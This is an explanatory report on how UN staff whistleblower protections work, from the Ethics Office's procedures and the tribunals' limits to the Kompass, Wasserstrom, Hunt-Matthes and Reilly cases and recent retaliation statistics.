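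The case has taken just over nine months from the day the duties were taken away. That is shorter than the 360 days that the US external review panel and the agency head's response can take after the agency has finished its own review. But the limits in steps 2 and 3 are only targets, and the 30 days start when the Ethics Office has everything it asked for. The UN Ethics Office's *Activities of the Ethics Office* (2026) reports that it met the 30-day limit in every review it completed in 2025, but this doesn't show how long complainants waited before the 30 days began.

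The original fraud report could have gone to someone other than OIOS. Under the policy, staff can also report misconduct to the head of their department or office, the Assistant Secretary-General for human resources, or the contact person for reports of sexual exploitation and abuse. The Ethics Office does not accept reports of misconduct, so a whistleblower who suffers retaliation has to deal with at least two offices.

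The Office of Internal Oversight Services (OIOS) is the safest choice for someone whose complaint is about a senior manager. The General Assembly created it in 1994 and made it operationally independent. The Secretary-General needs the Assembly's approval to appoint or remove its head, who serves a single five-year term. If OIOS has a conflict of interest in a retaliation case, the Ethics Office can recommend a different investigator, but the Secretary-General decides.

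If the Ethics Office turns down a complainant at step 2, the complainant has 30 days to ask the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel for a second review. The panel consists of the heads of the UN's ethics offices. In the second half of 2025, the alternate chair was the ethics director of the UN Development Programme, who does not work for the Secretariat. The alternate chair hears from both sides and can recommend that OIOS investigate. The Ethics Office must comply, and this is the only stage of the procedure at which a "recommendation" is binding.

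Step 5 is the weakest because the Ethics Office sends its recommendation to the head of the department where the retaliation happened, who may have approved the retaliation or be responsible for it. Taking the matter to the Secretary-General bypasses a hostile department head, but does not help a whistleblower who has accused the Secretary-General or a close adviser.

### Who has to prove what

The complainant's initial burden of proof is low. The Ethics Office asks whether the person made a protected report and whether there are grounds to presume that the report contributed to the harm. Timing can matter a lot. If a manager who had never criticised someone's work removes their duties a month after they reported fraud, most reviewers would want an explanation.

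Once the Ethics Office refers the case to OIOS, the UN must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. The UN Appeals Tribunal interprets this standard as "highly probable". Evidence that only just meets the lower US standard of "more likely than not" should therefore fail at the UN.

Under the policy, the UN's second defence is to prove that the manager did not act to punish, intimidate or injure the complainant. Suppose a whistleblower reports fraud, and their manager moves them to another team to keep them away from the colleagues they accused. The whistleblower has lost a job they liked because they reported the fraud, but the policy doesn't treat the move as retaliation if the manager's motive was really to avoid conflict.

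It's unclear how much this defence helps managers in practice. The policy joins the two defences with "or", so the UN has to prove only one. The Ethics Office's 2026 report joins them with "and", as though the UN had to prove both. If the office decides cases that way, complainants get more protection than the policy entitles them to.

The heavy burden of proof on the UN is also the Ethics Office's reason for keeping the policy narrow. In UN Today, the office gives the example of an employee who corrects a supervisor in front of senior managers. The angry supervisor then refuses the employee annual leave. The refusal might be an abuse of authority, but a different policy applies because the employee has not reported misconduct. The office argues that applying the special burden of proof to such disputes would undermine the extra protection meant for whistleblowers.

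According to the UN Ethics Office, testifying before a UN tribunal is not a protected activity under the whistleblower policy, nor is asking management to reconsider a decision. This exclusion is reasonable for a dispute about leave but less convincing for witnesses, whose evidence of misconduct may be as valuable as the original report. These people have other protection. The head of their office, once informed in writing, must monitor their situation, and tribunal judges can hear a witness in a closed session or leave the witness's name out of the judgment.

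### Protection while the case is open

The UN can help staff before any harm is done. If OIOS thinks a report puts someone at risk, and that person agrees, it tells the Ethics Office, which can then ask senior managers to monitor how the person is treated. In another of UN Today's examples, a staff member has reported their section chief to OIOS and their contract is up for renewal in three months. The Ethics Office would recommend that the UN conduct the renewal fairly. Someone who reported to their head of department instead would not get this referral, but they could send written notice to the head of their organisation, who would then have to monitor the situation.

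After the harm has happened, the Ethics Office can recommend interim measures to the Secretary-General while OIOS investigates. These include suspending the disputed action and, if the complainant agrees, moving them or giving them a different supervisor. Staff can also go on special leave with full pay. Such measures could keep a whistleblower employed for the months an investigation takes.

They have two limitations. The policy provides for them only once an investigation is under way, so a person may have to go through the preliminary review without them. The Secretary-General also has no deadline for responding, although the policy sets one for the final recommendation.

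A UN Dispute Tribunal judge can sometimes act faster by suspending a decision while management reconsiders it, if the decision looks unlawful, the case is urgent and the damage would be irreparable. The tribunal generally can't suspend a decision the UN has already carried out. So it can help a person whose contract ends next week, but probably not the staff member who lost their duties on 1 April.

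### When staff may report outside the UN

The staff regulations normally forbid UN employees to give unpublished information to any government, organisation or person without authorisation. The whistleblower policy makes an exception for reports that meet all three of the following conditions.

| Condition | How to meet it |
|---|---|
| The report is necessary | It must be needed to avoid a significant threat to public health and safety, substantive damage to the UN's operations, or a violation of national or international law. |
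| Internal channels are not usable | The person has grounds to fear retaliation, or someone is likely to hide or destroy the evidence, or the person has already reported internally and the UN has not told them in writing within six months what is happening. |
| No reward | The person accepts no payment or other benefit for the report. |

The exception covers reports to any "entity or individual" outside the internal channels, which could be the police, a member state's government or a newspaper. US intelligence law, by contrast, never protects disclosing classified information to the press, even if the wrongdoing is serious and the inspector general has long ignored it.

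The first condition isn't very hard to meet either, because much serious misconduct breaks some country's law. The second is much harder. Suppose an engineer at a UN camp discovers that the drinking water is contaminated and that managers are hiding the test results. The engineer reports this to OIOS on 1 January and hears nothing. The policy has no exception for emergencies, so despite the danger to health, it protects an outside report only from July unless the engineer also has grounds to fear retaliation or the loss of evidence.

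The UN can also easily prevent the six-month rule from applying. The January 2017 text requires it to inform the person of "the status of the matter". It could arguably do this by sending a short letter in the fifth month to say that the case is under review, even if it has made no decision.

The rules are unclear about whose retaliation a person must fear to be allowed to report externally first. The January 2017 English text refers to the people who would receive the internal report, while the French text of the revision refers to the people the report would accuse. The difference may be only a translation error, but it matters to someone who fears their boss and has no reason to fear OIOS. That person probably has to go to OIOS first under the English wording, but might be able to report externally immediately under the French.

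Whistleblowers have to judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions before they act. The Ethics Office gives confidential advice on how to report misconduct, but it doesn't rule on whether a disclosure was protected unless the person later complains of retaliation. Someone who misjudges the conditions may break the staff regulations and have no protection.

### What the tribunals can review

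The UN has two internal courts for staff disputes, the Dispute Tribunal and, above it, the Appeals Tribunal. The General Assembly appoints their judges for a single seven-year term. Only the Assembly can remove the judges, so the managers whose decisions they review can't dismiss them.

The tribunals review "administrative decisions", which are management decisions that directly affect a person's terms of employment, such as a refusal to renew a contract. They do not review recommendations by the Ethics Office, because a recommendation changes nothing for the employee until a manager acts on it.

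In *Nquyen-Kropp & Postica* (Judgment No. 2016-UNAT-673, 2016), the UN Appeals Tribunal heard the case of two staff members who had complained of retaliation under the 2005 policy. The Ethics Office found a prima facie case but later failed to make the recommendation it owed them. The Tribunal acknowledged this failure but still upheld the dismissal of the case. The current policy states the rule explicitly and also applies it to the alternate chair's recommendations.

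The reasoning is consistent, but it means a complainant cannot ask a judge to overturn the Ethics Office's or the alternate chair's finding that there is no prima facie case, even if it is wrong. If both wrongly reach that finding, OIOS will not investigate the retaliation. The complainant can still challenge the retaliatory decision itself, but without an investigator's report, and staff who allege an improper motive before the tribunals normally have to prove it.

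Since 2017, a complainant who wins at the Ethics Office has been able to go to the Dispute Tribunal if the head of department or the Secretary-General rejects the office's recommendation or does not act on it. The rejection or inaction must directly affect the complainant's terms of employment. US intelligence employees have no equivalent right when an agency head rejects a review panel's finding.

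Staff usually have 60 days to ask management to reconsider a decision before they can go to the Dispute Tribunal, and complaining to the Ethics Office does not extend this deadline. The UN Dispute Tribunal's *UNDT/2016/124, Wilson* (2016) confirms that such a complaint does not replace the tribunal's own filing requirements. The staff member who lost their duties on 1 April would have to write to management by 31 May, two weeks before the Ethics Office was due to finish its preliminary review. Anyone who waits for the Ethics Office may lose the right to contest the original decision, so it is safer to start both procedures at once.

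The tribunals' remedies are limited too. They can cancel a decision and award compensation, normally up to two years' net base salary. But in cases about an appointment, a promotion or a dismissal, the judges must also set a sum that the UN may pay instead of reversing the decision, so the UN can lose a case against a whistleblower it dismissed and still not take them back. Only current and former staff can use the tribunals. Interns, volunteers, consultants and individual contractors can ask the Ethics Office for protection, but they cannot go to the tribunals if a manager ignores the office's recommendation.

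### Who controls the Ethics Office

The Secretary-General appoints the head of the Ethics Office, who is "accountable to the Secretary-General", according to the bulletin that set up the office (United Nations, 2005). The head of OIOS is more secure, because the Secretary-General cannot appoint or remove that person alone. In the US, the Director of National Intelligence cannot dismiss the Intelligence Community Inspector General.

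Most of the office's money comes from the UN's regular budget, which the Secretary-General proposes and the General Assembly approves. In 2025 it had $2.6 million from that budget, plus some peacekeeping funds and fees from other UN bodies. Its 12 posts served about 46,800 people, or one post for every 3,900. Only 14% of the requests it received that year were about retaliation. Its staff also answer questions about gifts and outside jobs, and run a programme in which 5,492 people had to declare their financial interests.

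The office spent years asking for more independence. In Armstrong (2022), in *Statement by Ms. Elia Yi Armstrong, Director, before the Fifth Committee*, its director at the time reminded the Assembly's budget committee of six proposals that the Secretary-General had made four years in a row. Three needed the Assembly's approval:

- The office would present its annual report directly to the Assembly. Until then, the report was formally the Secretary-General's.
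- It could consult the UN's independent audit committee about a matter in which the Secretary-General might have a conflict of interest.
- The next head would hold the higher rank of Assistant Secretary-General, with easier access to senior decision-makers.

The other three were a term limit for the head, security of tenure, and restrictions on working for the UN afterwards. Tenure matters because a head on a short contract depends on the Secretary-General to renew it. When the UN system's inspectors recommended that every new ethics head receive a contract for the full term, UN organisations only partly supported the idea because they wanted to keep some flexibility.

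In April 2023 the Assembly approved the first proposal. The office now writes to member states in its own name, so the Secretary-General cannot quietly remove a criticism from its report. The second proposal would have done more for whistleblowers, because it addressed cases personally involving the Secretary-General.

Direct reporting lets the office address the member states, but they still have to pay attention. The UN General Assembly's *Report on the activities of the Ethics Office* records that later in 2023 the budget committee proposed a one-line response to the office's report, in which the Assembly simply "takes note" of it. The Assembly has engaged more since then, and its resolution on the 2024 report asked the office to keep working on conflicts of interest, including those of former staff.

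The Ethics Office could also tell member states how often department heads and the Secretary-General follow its recommendations. Its 2026 report gives the number of cases in which it found retaliation, but not this information. Without it, the General Assembly cannot easily tell whether UN managers are correcting the retaliation that the office finds. The US Intelligence Community Inspector General must give Congress equivalent information about the external review panels every year.

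## What happened to Anders Kompass, and what did his case show?

Between 19 May and 24 June 2014, a UN human rights officer and colleagues from UNICEF, the UN children's agency, interviewed six boys aged 8 to 13 in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic. The boys said that soldiers near a camp for people who had fled the civil war had sexually abused them or other children in exchange for food or small sums of money. Most of the soldiers they accused belonged to Sangaris, a French force that the Security Council had authorised but the UN did not command.

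These dates come from the United Nations' *Report of an independent review on sexual exploitation and abuse* (2016), an outside panel's findings that the UN sent to its member states. The panel found that the peacekeeping mission did little in response. The head of the mission received the first two boys' accounts on 1 June and took no action. The head of its human rights section included the allegations in broader reports about several countries' troops, and wrote that staff had deliberately chosen not to single out the allegations. On 26 June the human rights officer sent her six pages of interview notes to a colleague in Geneva without telling the section head.

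### From Geneva to the French investigators

The notes reached Anders Kompass, a Swede who directed field operations at the UN human rights office in Geneva, in mid-July. On 23 July he told France's deputy ambassador there about the allegations. The diplomat asked for a copy of the notes, and Kompass handed one over with the names of the children, the witnesses and the UN staff still in it.

The French ambassador thanked him in a letter dated 30 July, and French investigators were in Bangui by 1 August. On 7 August Kompass told his supervisor, the Deputy High Commissioner for Human Rights, what he had done and gave her a copy of the notes. By then many UN officials in Geneva and Bangui knew that France had the names, and none of them asked for an investigation of Kompass.

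The UN's immunity soon hindered the French inquiry. When the investigators asked to interview the human rights officer, UN lawyers told them to send written questions instead. The lawyers also told her not to identify victims or witnesses, although they knew France already had the names. The Secretary-General waived her immunity in July 2015, almost a year after the investigators had first contacted her.

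### How the UN came to suspend him

Zeid Ra'ad Al Hussein became High Commissioner for Human Rights in September 2014. In October his office asked OIOS, the UN's internal investigators, to find out whether Kompass had passed confidential information to a different member state. That investigation was still open on 6 March 2015, when Zeid learned that Kompass had given France the notes. Zeid had known since the autumn that someone had given them to France, but he had not asked who.

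On 10 March Zeid heard that OIOS would probably clear Kompass of the earlier allegation. Two days later the Deputy High Commissioner, acting for Zeid, asked Kompass to resign, but he refused.

Zeid then turned to the officials who were supposed to be independent of managers like him. On 20 March, at a retreat for senior UN staff in Turin, he discussed Kompass with the heads of OIOS, the Ethics Office and human resources. Susana Malcorra, the Secretary-General's chief of staff, had asked them to attend. Zeid was so unsure of the facts that he wrongly told them the abuse had happened in Mali. The group collected written statements, and several of its members met again on 8 April.

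The next day Zeid asked for a formal investigation, and the head of OIOS opened one within hours. The director of the Ethics Office, who did not yet know this, was still recommending that someone ask Kompass to clarify what had happened. On 17 April the UN placed him on leave with full pay. Miranda Brown, who had worked under Kompass and supported his decision to tell the French, testified to a US Senate committee that he was escorted from his office (*Testimony of Miranda Brown*, 2016).

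### Why the Tribunal lifted the suspension

On 29 April, the day The Guardian broke the story, Kompass asked the UN Dispute Tribunal to suspend his leave. Judge Thomas Laker granted the request on 5 May. The United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Order on an Application for Suspension of Action* (2015) rests on doubts about who decided to place him on leave and why.

The acting head of the UN's Geneva office had placed Kompass on leave. That official had the power to place the Geneva office's own staff on leave, but the human rights office is a separate body that only buys administrative services from it. Laker had "serious and reasonable doubts" that the power extended to Kompass.

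Laker also doubted the UN's reason for the leave. UN rules allowed this kind of leave if someone's conduct might endanger staff or the organisation, or if they might destroy or hide evidence. The UN relied on the risk to evidence. But Kompass had never denied giving France the notes, and he had known since 12 March that his superiors wanted him gone, so he had already had five weeks to destroy evidence. Leave would not have stopped him from telephoning witnesses either.

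The UN's argument was stronger than this suggests. Kompass supervised people who might have to testify against him, and the UN told the Tribunal that the person who wrote the notes feared "problems" because of this. He was also under investigation for the earlier alleged leak. But Laker found no sign that Kompass meant to interfere with anyone, and disregarded the earlier investigation because the UN had not mentioned it when it told Kompass why he was on leave.

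The order was provisional. Laker ruled only that the leave looked unlawful, that the matter was urgent and that the damage to Kompass's reputation would be irreparable. In *The Anders Kompass Case*, the barrister Rishi Gulati overstates this slightly by reading the order as a finding that the official had no authority. But Gulati is right that the speed was impressive. Kompass could not go to a national court, and he had a remedy six days after he asked for one. The UN cancelled the leave on 14 May.

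Whistleblower protection played no part in this. The policy does not appear in the order, and the same arguments would have worked for a director accused of falsifying expenses. By the Deputy High Commissioner's account, Kompass told her that the public would not like to see the UN treat a whistleblower this way. But in his written statement he did not claim to be one. He said he had done his job and told his supervisor about it, and he never asked the Ethics Office for protection.

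In July Kompass asked Laker to halt the investigation. He argued that the head of OIOS had already made up her mind, because she had written in an email that for someone at his level "ignorance will not be an excuse". Laker refused on 10 July. He explained in the United Nations Dispute Tribunal's *Order on a Motion for Interim Measures* (2015) that the Tribunal could not review the opening of an investigation, which is only a step towards a decision it can review.

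Laker thought there might be an exception for an investigation with an obvious and fundamental flaw, but he found no such flaw here. The head of OIOS had bypassed her office's usual procedure, but she had the legal power to open a case herself and had said that this one was politically sensitive. Kompass was therefore back at work while an office he considered biased continued to investigate him.

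### What the independent panel found

On 22 June 2015, Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon appointed three outside lawyers, chaired by former Canadian Supreme Court judge Marie Deschamps, to examine how the UN had handled the allegations. *Taking Action on Sexual Exploitation and Abuse by Peacekeepers* (Deschamps, Jallow and Sooka, 2015), dated 17 December, described a "gross institutional failure". The panel also decided whether each of nine officials had abused their authority. A finding of abuse required both a serious misuse of the official's position and some resulting harm.

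| Official | What the panel found | Abuse of authority? |
|---|---|---|
| Head of the mission in Bangui | Ignored repeated warnings about the abuse | Yes |
| Head of the mission's human rights section | Obscured the allegations and did not protect the children | Yes |
| Head of OIOS | Compromised her independence and opened the investigation without a proper assessment | Yes |
| Zeid, the High Commissioner | Assumed that Kompass had a selfish motive and pursued him with "single-minded determination" | No |
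| Malcorra, the Secretary-General's chief of staff | Helped to set up a meeting that put independent offices at risk | No |
| Director of the Ethics Office | Took part in two meetings about disciplining Kompass | No |
| Head of UN peacekeeping | Took troops accused of serious abuses into the mission | No |
| A senior officer on the Secretary-General's staff | Wrongly said he had told the Deputy Secretary-General about the allegations | No finding |
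| Kompass | Acted within his authority, but could have done more to protect the names | No |

The panel cleared Kompass because sharing information with governments was part of his work. The human rights office's policies allow staff to give confidential reports to people who need to know, and UN human rights staff around the world told the panel that they often raise abuses informally with officials. Kompass's job description included holding informal meetings with governments. Some colleagues believed he had wanted a favour from France, but the panel looked for evidence of this and found none.

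The panel was much harder on the head of OIOS than Laker had been five months earlier. Laker had to decide whether the investigation was so plainly defective that a judge should step in before it finished, while the panel asked whether the head of OIOS had done her job properly. It thought she should have wondered why Zeid was calling the disclosure a leak when the French had acknowledged it in an official letter, and why it had become urgent after seven months. She had personally opened only a few investigations, and two of them were into Kompass.

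The finding on the Ethics Office is less severe, but it should worry anyone who might need that office. The panel cleared its director of abuse because she made no decision about Kompass and he never asked her for protection. If he had, he would have been asking someone who had already sat in on two discussions of how to discipline him. In her reply, the former director pointed out that the Ethics Office represents neither managers nor staff, which is a good reason for it to stay out of such meetings.

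Zeid escaped an adverse finding because the people he approached were about as senior as he was and could have refused. Although this looks lenient towards the man who started the process, OIOS and the Ethics Office did not refuse him, even though their independence is meant to let them do so.

### Did Kompass put the children at risk?

The UN's strongest complaint was that Kompass had given the names of alleged child victims to diplomats from the country whose soldiers the children accused. In a reply that Deschamps and colleagues annexed to their findings, Zeid, who had once advised the Secretary-General on sexual abuse by peacekeepers, wrote that he was shocked to learn what Kompass had done. No court supervised the exchange, and children of that age could hardly have given informed consent.

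Zeid also argued that Kompass had no excuse for acting alone. Zeid's predecessor was in Geneva for almost all of the three weeks before Kompass told her deputy, and she had spent much of her career on accountability for sexual violence. If Kompass had told her, she could have had the names removed and taken the notes to France's judicial authorities at the highest level.

The panel found this concern for the children hard to believe. When UNICEF learned in August 2014 that France had the names, it treated the disclosure as a "procedural mistake". Nobody moved the children out of the camp or checked whether they were safe until May 2015, after the press had reported the story. The panel therefore thought the UN was "disingenuous" in March 2015 when it called the disclosure misconduct.

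That is a good argument about the UN's sincerity. But the failure of UNICEF and the mission to react to the disclosure is very weak evidence of how risky it was, because the panel had found that they neglected these children in almost every way. They had not even arranged a medical examination.

The panel had reservations about Kompass's conduct. UN staff do not usually share raw interview notes, and it thought he should have obtained a written promise of confidentiality from the French, who had given him only a spoken one. It also criticised an email to Bangui in which he said he had told the French "orally and informally" but did not mention giving them the notes. Kompass replied that he had spoken to the head of the human rights section about the notes. He agreed that there should be a policy on written assurances, but said that there was none at the time and that negotiating one might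 have left children exposed to further abuse.

The best defence of the unredacted copy is that when France used the official route, the UN took until July 2015 to agree to release the full notes, although it knew France already had them. If Kompass had blacked out the names, the investigators might well have spent their week in Bangui unable to find the boys. He could still have tried harder to make sure nobody else saw the document.

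### What became of Kompass, the officials and the soldiers

OIOS closed the case on 8 January 2016, nine months after opening it, without substantiating the allegations. Brown told the Senate committee in April that Kompass had received no apology or thanks. Kompass resigned that June, saying that nobody had held the officials who abused their authority accountable. He later became Sweden's ambassador to Guatemala.

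The officials suffered few formal consequences. The head of the mission, Babacar Gaye, had resigned in August 2015, four months before the panel reported. He accepted responsibility for any shortcomings but denied abusing his authority, on the grounds that he shared the duty to act with the human rights office. The head of his human rights section, who had moved to another UN post in the country, accused the panel of making him a scapegoat to protect its "principals" in New York and Geneva. He was right that his reports had reached several offices that did nothing with them. The head of OIOS and the director of the Ethics Office had left before the panel published its findings. Zeid served until 2018, and Malcorra became Argentina's foreign minister.

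No French soldier stood trial. At one stage France was investigating up to 14 soldiers, according to a Guardian report that Gulati quotes. In January 2018 French investigating judges dismissed the case without charging anyone. Prosecutors had concluded that the children's accounts varied too much to support charges, but did not rule out that abuse had taken place.

The UN may have contributed to this result. The French interviewed the children in June 2015, a year after the UN had, and the panel thought investigators might have lost evidence because of the argument over immunity. Kompass's disclosure led to an investigation within days. It is less certain that it also stopped the abuse. Brown says the abuse seems to have continued until he acted, but she does not say how she knows it ended then.

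### Would UN policy have protected him?

If Kompass had claimed protection as a whistleblower, the UN's 2005 policy would have applied. It set the same conditions for reporting outside the UN as the 2017 policy that replaced it, but the two differ on whose wrongdoing a protected report can be about.

| Condition | 2005 policy | 2017 policy |
|---|---|---|
| The policy covers this kind of wrongdoing | No | Yes |
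| The report is necessary to avoid serious harm or a breach of the law | Probably met | Probably met |
| Internal channels are not usable | Not met | Not met |
| The person accepts no reward | Met | Met |

The 2005 policy protected people who reported misconduct by UN staff, and French soldiers were not UN staff. Brown blames this definition for leaving Kompass unprotected. Kompass might have argued that he was also exposing the mission's leaders, who were UN staff and had kept the allegations quiet, but he did not present his disclosure that way. The January 2017 policy, issued seven months after he resigned, closed this gap.

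Kompass had a good case that telling France was necessary. One of the boys had described abuse that was still going on, and the human rights officer had already warned French officers in Bangui in May, apparently without result. But France would have heard about the allegations anyway, because the UN's special representative for children and armed conflict raised them with a French diplomat in New York on 31 July. She had only an outline, though, and Kompass could not have counted on her to raise them.

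Kompass would not have met the policy's condition on internal channels. He does not seem to have feared retaliation, since he told his supervisor what he had done two weeks after first speaking to the French. He had reason to distrust the mission, because a colleague had warned that its reports often failed to reach Geneva. But he could have gone to the High Commissioner or OIOS, and there is no evidence that either would have hidden the notes. He also had not reported internally first and then waited the policy's six months without a response. Doing so would have kept the notes from France until at least mid-January 2015.

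So the current policy would probably not protect Kompass, the UN's best-known whistleblower. The panel's findings support the view that he did not need whistleblower protection, because sharing the notes was part of his job. But he had to wait 17 months for those findings, and in the meantime the High Commissioner had treated the same conduct as grounds for suspension.

### What a junior official would have lacked

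Kompass's rank helped him most, because a director whose job description includes informal talks with governments can plausibly say that a conversation with an ambassador is ordinary work. The human rights officer in Bangui had the same information but was there on a temporary assignment. If she had given a French diplomat the boys' names, she could have pointed to the general practice of talking to local officials, but she would have found it much harder to claim the authority to hand over the notes.

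Kompass was also fortunate in the government he told. France sent investigators and a letter of thanks, which the human rights office entered in its own records on 5 August 2014. The letter made it hard to accuse him of acting in secret. A less cooperative government might have suppressed the notes or complained to the UN about them, leaving him with neither an investigation nor a letter.

Publicity led Ban to appoint the independent panel, after a campaign group called AIDS-Free World had obtained internal documents about senior officials' treatment of Kompass. Brown believes that without the panel, OIOS might well have found against him. This is plausible given how the investigation began, but OIOS had been ready to clear him of the earlier allegation in March 2015, before any of this was public. Publicity also did harm. Zeid complained that a few days after the suspension, somebody sent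 the notes to the press with the children's names still in them, which exposed the children's identities to far more people than Kompass had.

The Tribunal is the protection that a junior official could most easily have used. Kompass's lawyers came from the UN's own legal assistance office for staff, so he did not need money or connections to get his order. But he had a decision to challenge, whereas a manager who wants to get rid of somebody on a short contract can simply wait for it to end. Brown said that most junior human rights officers have contracts of one or two years, that the tribunals are reluctant to interfere with renewals, and that staff who win their cases rarely get their jobs back. Even Kompass's contract was due to expire on 8 July 2015, nine weeks after the order. The UN kept him on, when dropping him would have been front-page news.

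Brown told the senators that she had lost her job at the human rights office for speaking up. By her own dates, however, she left that job in December 2014, and she did not write to US diplomats about the UN's treatment of Kompass until 22 April 2015. Before leaving, she had also reported wrongdoing at another UN organisation. She may have meant that she lost the job because of that report, but her testimony does not settle this. When she testified, she still hoped that Zeid would reinstate her.

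Brown is more persuasive about the staff she supervised. One was a junior officer in South Sudan who spent long periods as the only human rights officer in a remote camp. This officer promptly reported killings, torture and rape in the surrounding conflict. She also knew of abuses by peacekeepers, but they guarded the camp, and she feared they would take revenge on the victims or on her. When Brown visited, the officer told her about the abuses and said she had been too scared to report them.

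## How often do UN staff win protection?

The UN's retaliation figures cover only cases in which somebody contacts the Ethics Office, so the frightened officer in South Sudan would not appear in them. In 2025 the office received 284 enquiries about retaliation, more than twice as many as in 2021. Only 72 were requests for protection. Another 182 were requests for advice, 20 were requests for a second opinion on an earlier decision, and 10 were warnings from OIOS, the UN's investigators, that someone might be at risk.

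| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enquiries | 128 | 139 | 184 | 219 | 284 | 954 |
| Preliminary reviews opened | 37 | 50 | 54 | 56 | 72 | 269 |
| Preliminary reviews completed | 34 | 45 | 40 | 55 | 49 | 223 |
| Prima facie case found | 3 | 11 | 3 | 12 | 10 | 39 |
| Retaliation established after investigation | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 14 |

Over the five years, the office found a prima facie case in 39 of the 223 reviews it completed, or about 17%. The rate was about 24% in 2022 and 8% in 2023, but the numbers are so small that a few cases can change it substantially.

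Dividing the five findings of retaliation in 2025 by the 49 completed reviews gives 10%, but this isn't a success rate because the two numbers mostly cover different people. Three of the five successful cases began in 2023 and one in 2024, so only one person both asked for protection and won in 2025. The 49 reviews include eight that the office had opened in 2024.

A fairer method is to follow the 72 requests from 2025. By the end of that year, the office had completed 41 reviews, 23 were still open, and the complainants had abandoned or withdrawn eight. Nine of the 41 led to a prima facie finding, and one of those nine led to a finding of retaliation. More of these people may win in 2026 or 2027, so the success rate for 2025 can't be calculated yet. The three people whose cases began in 2023 waited at least a year for a result, and possibly almost three.

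Staff whose cases reach an investigation have much better odds. The office received ten investigation reports in 2025 and found retaliation in five of them. In the unpublished US review of claims from 2010 to 2016, inspectors general upheld one of the 61 claims they investigated. The difference is probably due in part to the UN's rules, which put a heavier burden of proof on the employer. Screening may also contribute, since the UN sends about one complaint in six to investigators, while the US offices investigated almost one in three.

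### What second reviews add

The director of the Ethics Office also chairs the Ethics Panel and, as chair, reviews decisions by the ethics offices of other UN bodies, such as the UN Development Programme. In 2025 the chair completed ten of these reviews and overturned four decisions. Over the previous four years, the chair overturned three out of 30.

The alternate chair handles second reviews for Secretariat staff. The office's table shows that the alternate chair overturned no decisions in 2025, but it counts only requests that arrived that year. With the backlog from 2023 and 2024 included, the alternate chair upheld 17 decisions and overturned two, and seven requests were still pending.

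Four reversals in ten is a worrying rate, but ten cases are too few to establish a trend. People with stronger claims may also be more likely to ask for a second review. A reversal gets the complainant only an investigation. But the reversals show that experienced ethics officers can disagree about whether the same file warrants one, so a person who accepts the first refusal may be giving up too early.

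### Are the claims weak, or is the filter too narrow?

Many requests may fail because they don't belong under the whistleblower policy. The heavy burden of proof on the UN makes the policy attractive to anyone in a dispute with a manager. The Ethics Office sends people with other problems to the ombudsman, the legal assistance office or human resources. If most of the rejected requests fall outside the policy, a rate of 17% is a sign that the screening works.

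But the preliminary review may also be rejecting valid claims. It only has to decide whether a case deserves an investigation, so we would expect many investigations to find nothing. Half of the ten investigations found retaliation, so some of the cases the office only just rejected were probably genuine too. Ten is a small sample, though, and the borderline cases could be much weaker than the average case investigated.

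The office could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing its reasons for rejecting requests. It rejected 39 in 2025, but its annual report does not separate people who had made no protected report from people who had made one but could not link it to the harm. Someone in the second group may have a good case but no access to the manager's emails, which might show the link.

The UN system's own inspectors criticised its protection for whistleblowers. In *Review of whistle-blower policies and practices in United Nations system organizations*, Cronin and Afifi (2018) examined 28 organisations for the Joint Inspection Unit, the system's external oversight body. The General Assembly elects the unit's inspectors, so they do not depend on the managers they criticise. Cronin and Afifi found policies "marked by inconsistencies and limitations in operational effectiveness", as Lieberman (2018)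 reported, and concluded that staff who witness misconduct are unlikely to report it. Raja (2018), in *Improvements needed to whistleblower policies in UN system*, reported that the inspectors also saw some progress but wanted every organisation to improve both its written policy and its treatment of people who report.

The review predates the figures above, but its finding about staff silence makes them harder to interpret. Enquiries may have doubled because managers retaliate more often, or because more staff now trust the Ethics Office enough to contact it.

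### Wasserstrom and Hunt-Matthes

Two older cases helped establish the rule that judges cannot review the Ethics Office's conclusions. James Wasserstrom, an American who oversaw public utilities for the UN mission in Kosovo, reported suspected corruption involving senior mission officials in 2007. The UN closed his office. UN police detained him and searched his home, and the mission put up posters of him at its gates. The Ethics Office found a prima facie case of retaliation, but the investigators found no evidence that these measures were retaliatory, and the office accepted their conclusion.

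The Dispute Tribunal disagreed in 2012 and later awarded Wasserstrom $65,000 in damages and costs, a small fraction of what he had asked for. In 2014 the Appeals Tribunal reversed the ruling on the Ethics Office, finding that the office's conclusion was not a decision that judges could review.

Caroline Hunt-Matthes, an investigator at the UN refugee agency, said that managers had obstructed her inquiry into an alleged rape by a staff member in Sri Lanka, and that she lost her job in 2004 as a result. The Ethics Office found no prima facie case, but the Dispute Tribunal ruled that the office was wrong. According to the UN's official case summaries, the Secretary-General appealed. The Appeals Tribunal sided with the UN in 2014 on the same ground as in Wasserstrom's case.

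Both people had persuaded a judge who closely reviewed how the Ethics Office had handled their complaints. They lost on appeal because the judge had no power to conduct that review, and neither appeal ruling found that the UN had treated them fairly.

### Emma Reilly and the names given to China

Emma Reilly, a lawyer, joined the UN human rights office in Geneva in 2012. In February 2013 she objected that the office was telling the Chinese government which activists planned to attend sessions of the Human Rights Council. By her account, China's diplomats would send a list of about a dozen names, and the office would tell them which of those people were coming.

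In a statement carried by Scoop's *Whistleblower Rejects UN Denial That It Handed Names Of Dissidents To China* (2021), the UN acknowledged confirming names but said it had done so only for well-known people, who faced no additional risk because their names were already public, and that it had stopped in 2015. Reilly called this "laughable". She later testified that the UN's own lawyers had told an earlier hearing that the practice had not stopped.

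An activist testified about the danger, and the UN did not seriously challenge his evidence. He said he publicised his visits to the Council only afterwards, to protect his family, and that his brother had spent several months of 2019 under city arrest. He did not link the arrest to any name the UN had confirmed, but his evidence showed why an activist might want a visit kept quiet beforehand.

Reilly first asked for protection from retaliation in 2016, and the Ethics Office found no prima facie case. In February 2017, after the press published a confidential memo about her allegations, the human rights office issued a press release asserting that she had never faced reprisals. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2022-UNAT-1309* (2022) found the press release lawful.

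Reilly asked for protection again in October 2019. She had helped to accuse a former deputy head of the human rights office of misrepresenting her academic qualifications, and the office had then transferred Reilly to another section. The Ethics Office agreed that her report was protected but saw no link between it and the transfer. In July 2020 the alternate chair of the Ethics Panel overturned this decision, finding a prima facie case of retaliation, which he wrote had been constant since 2013.

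### The investigation that never took place

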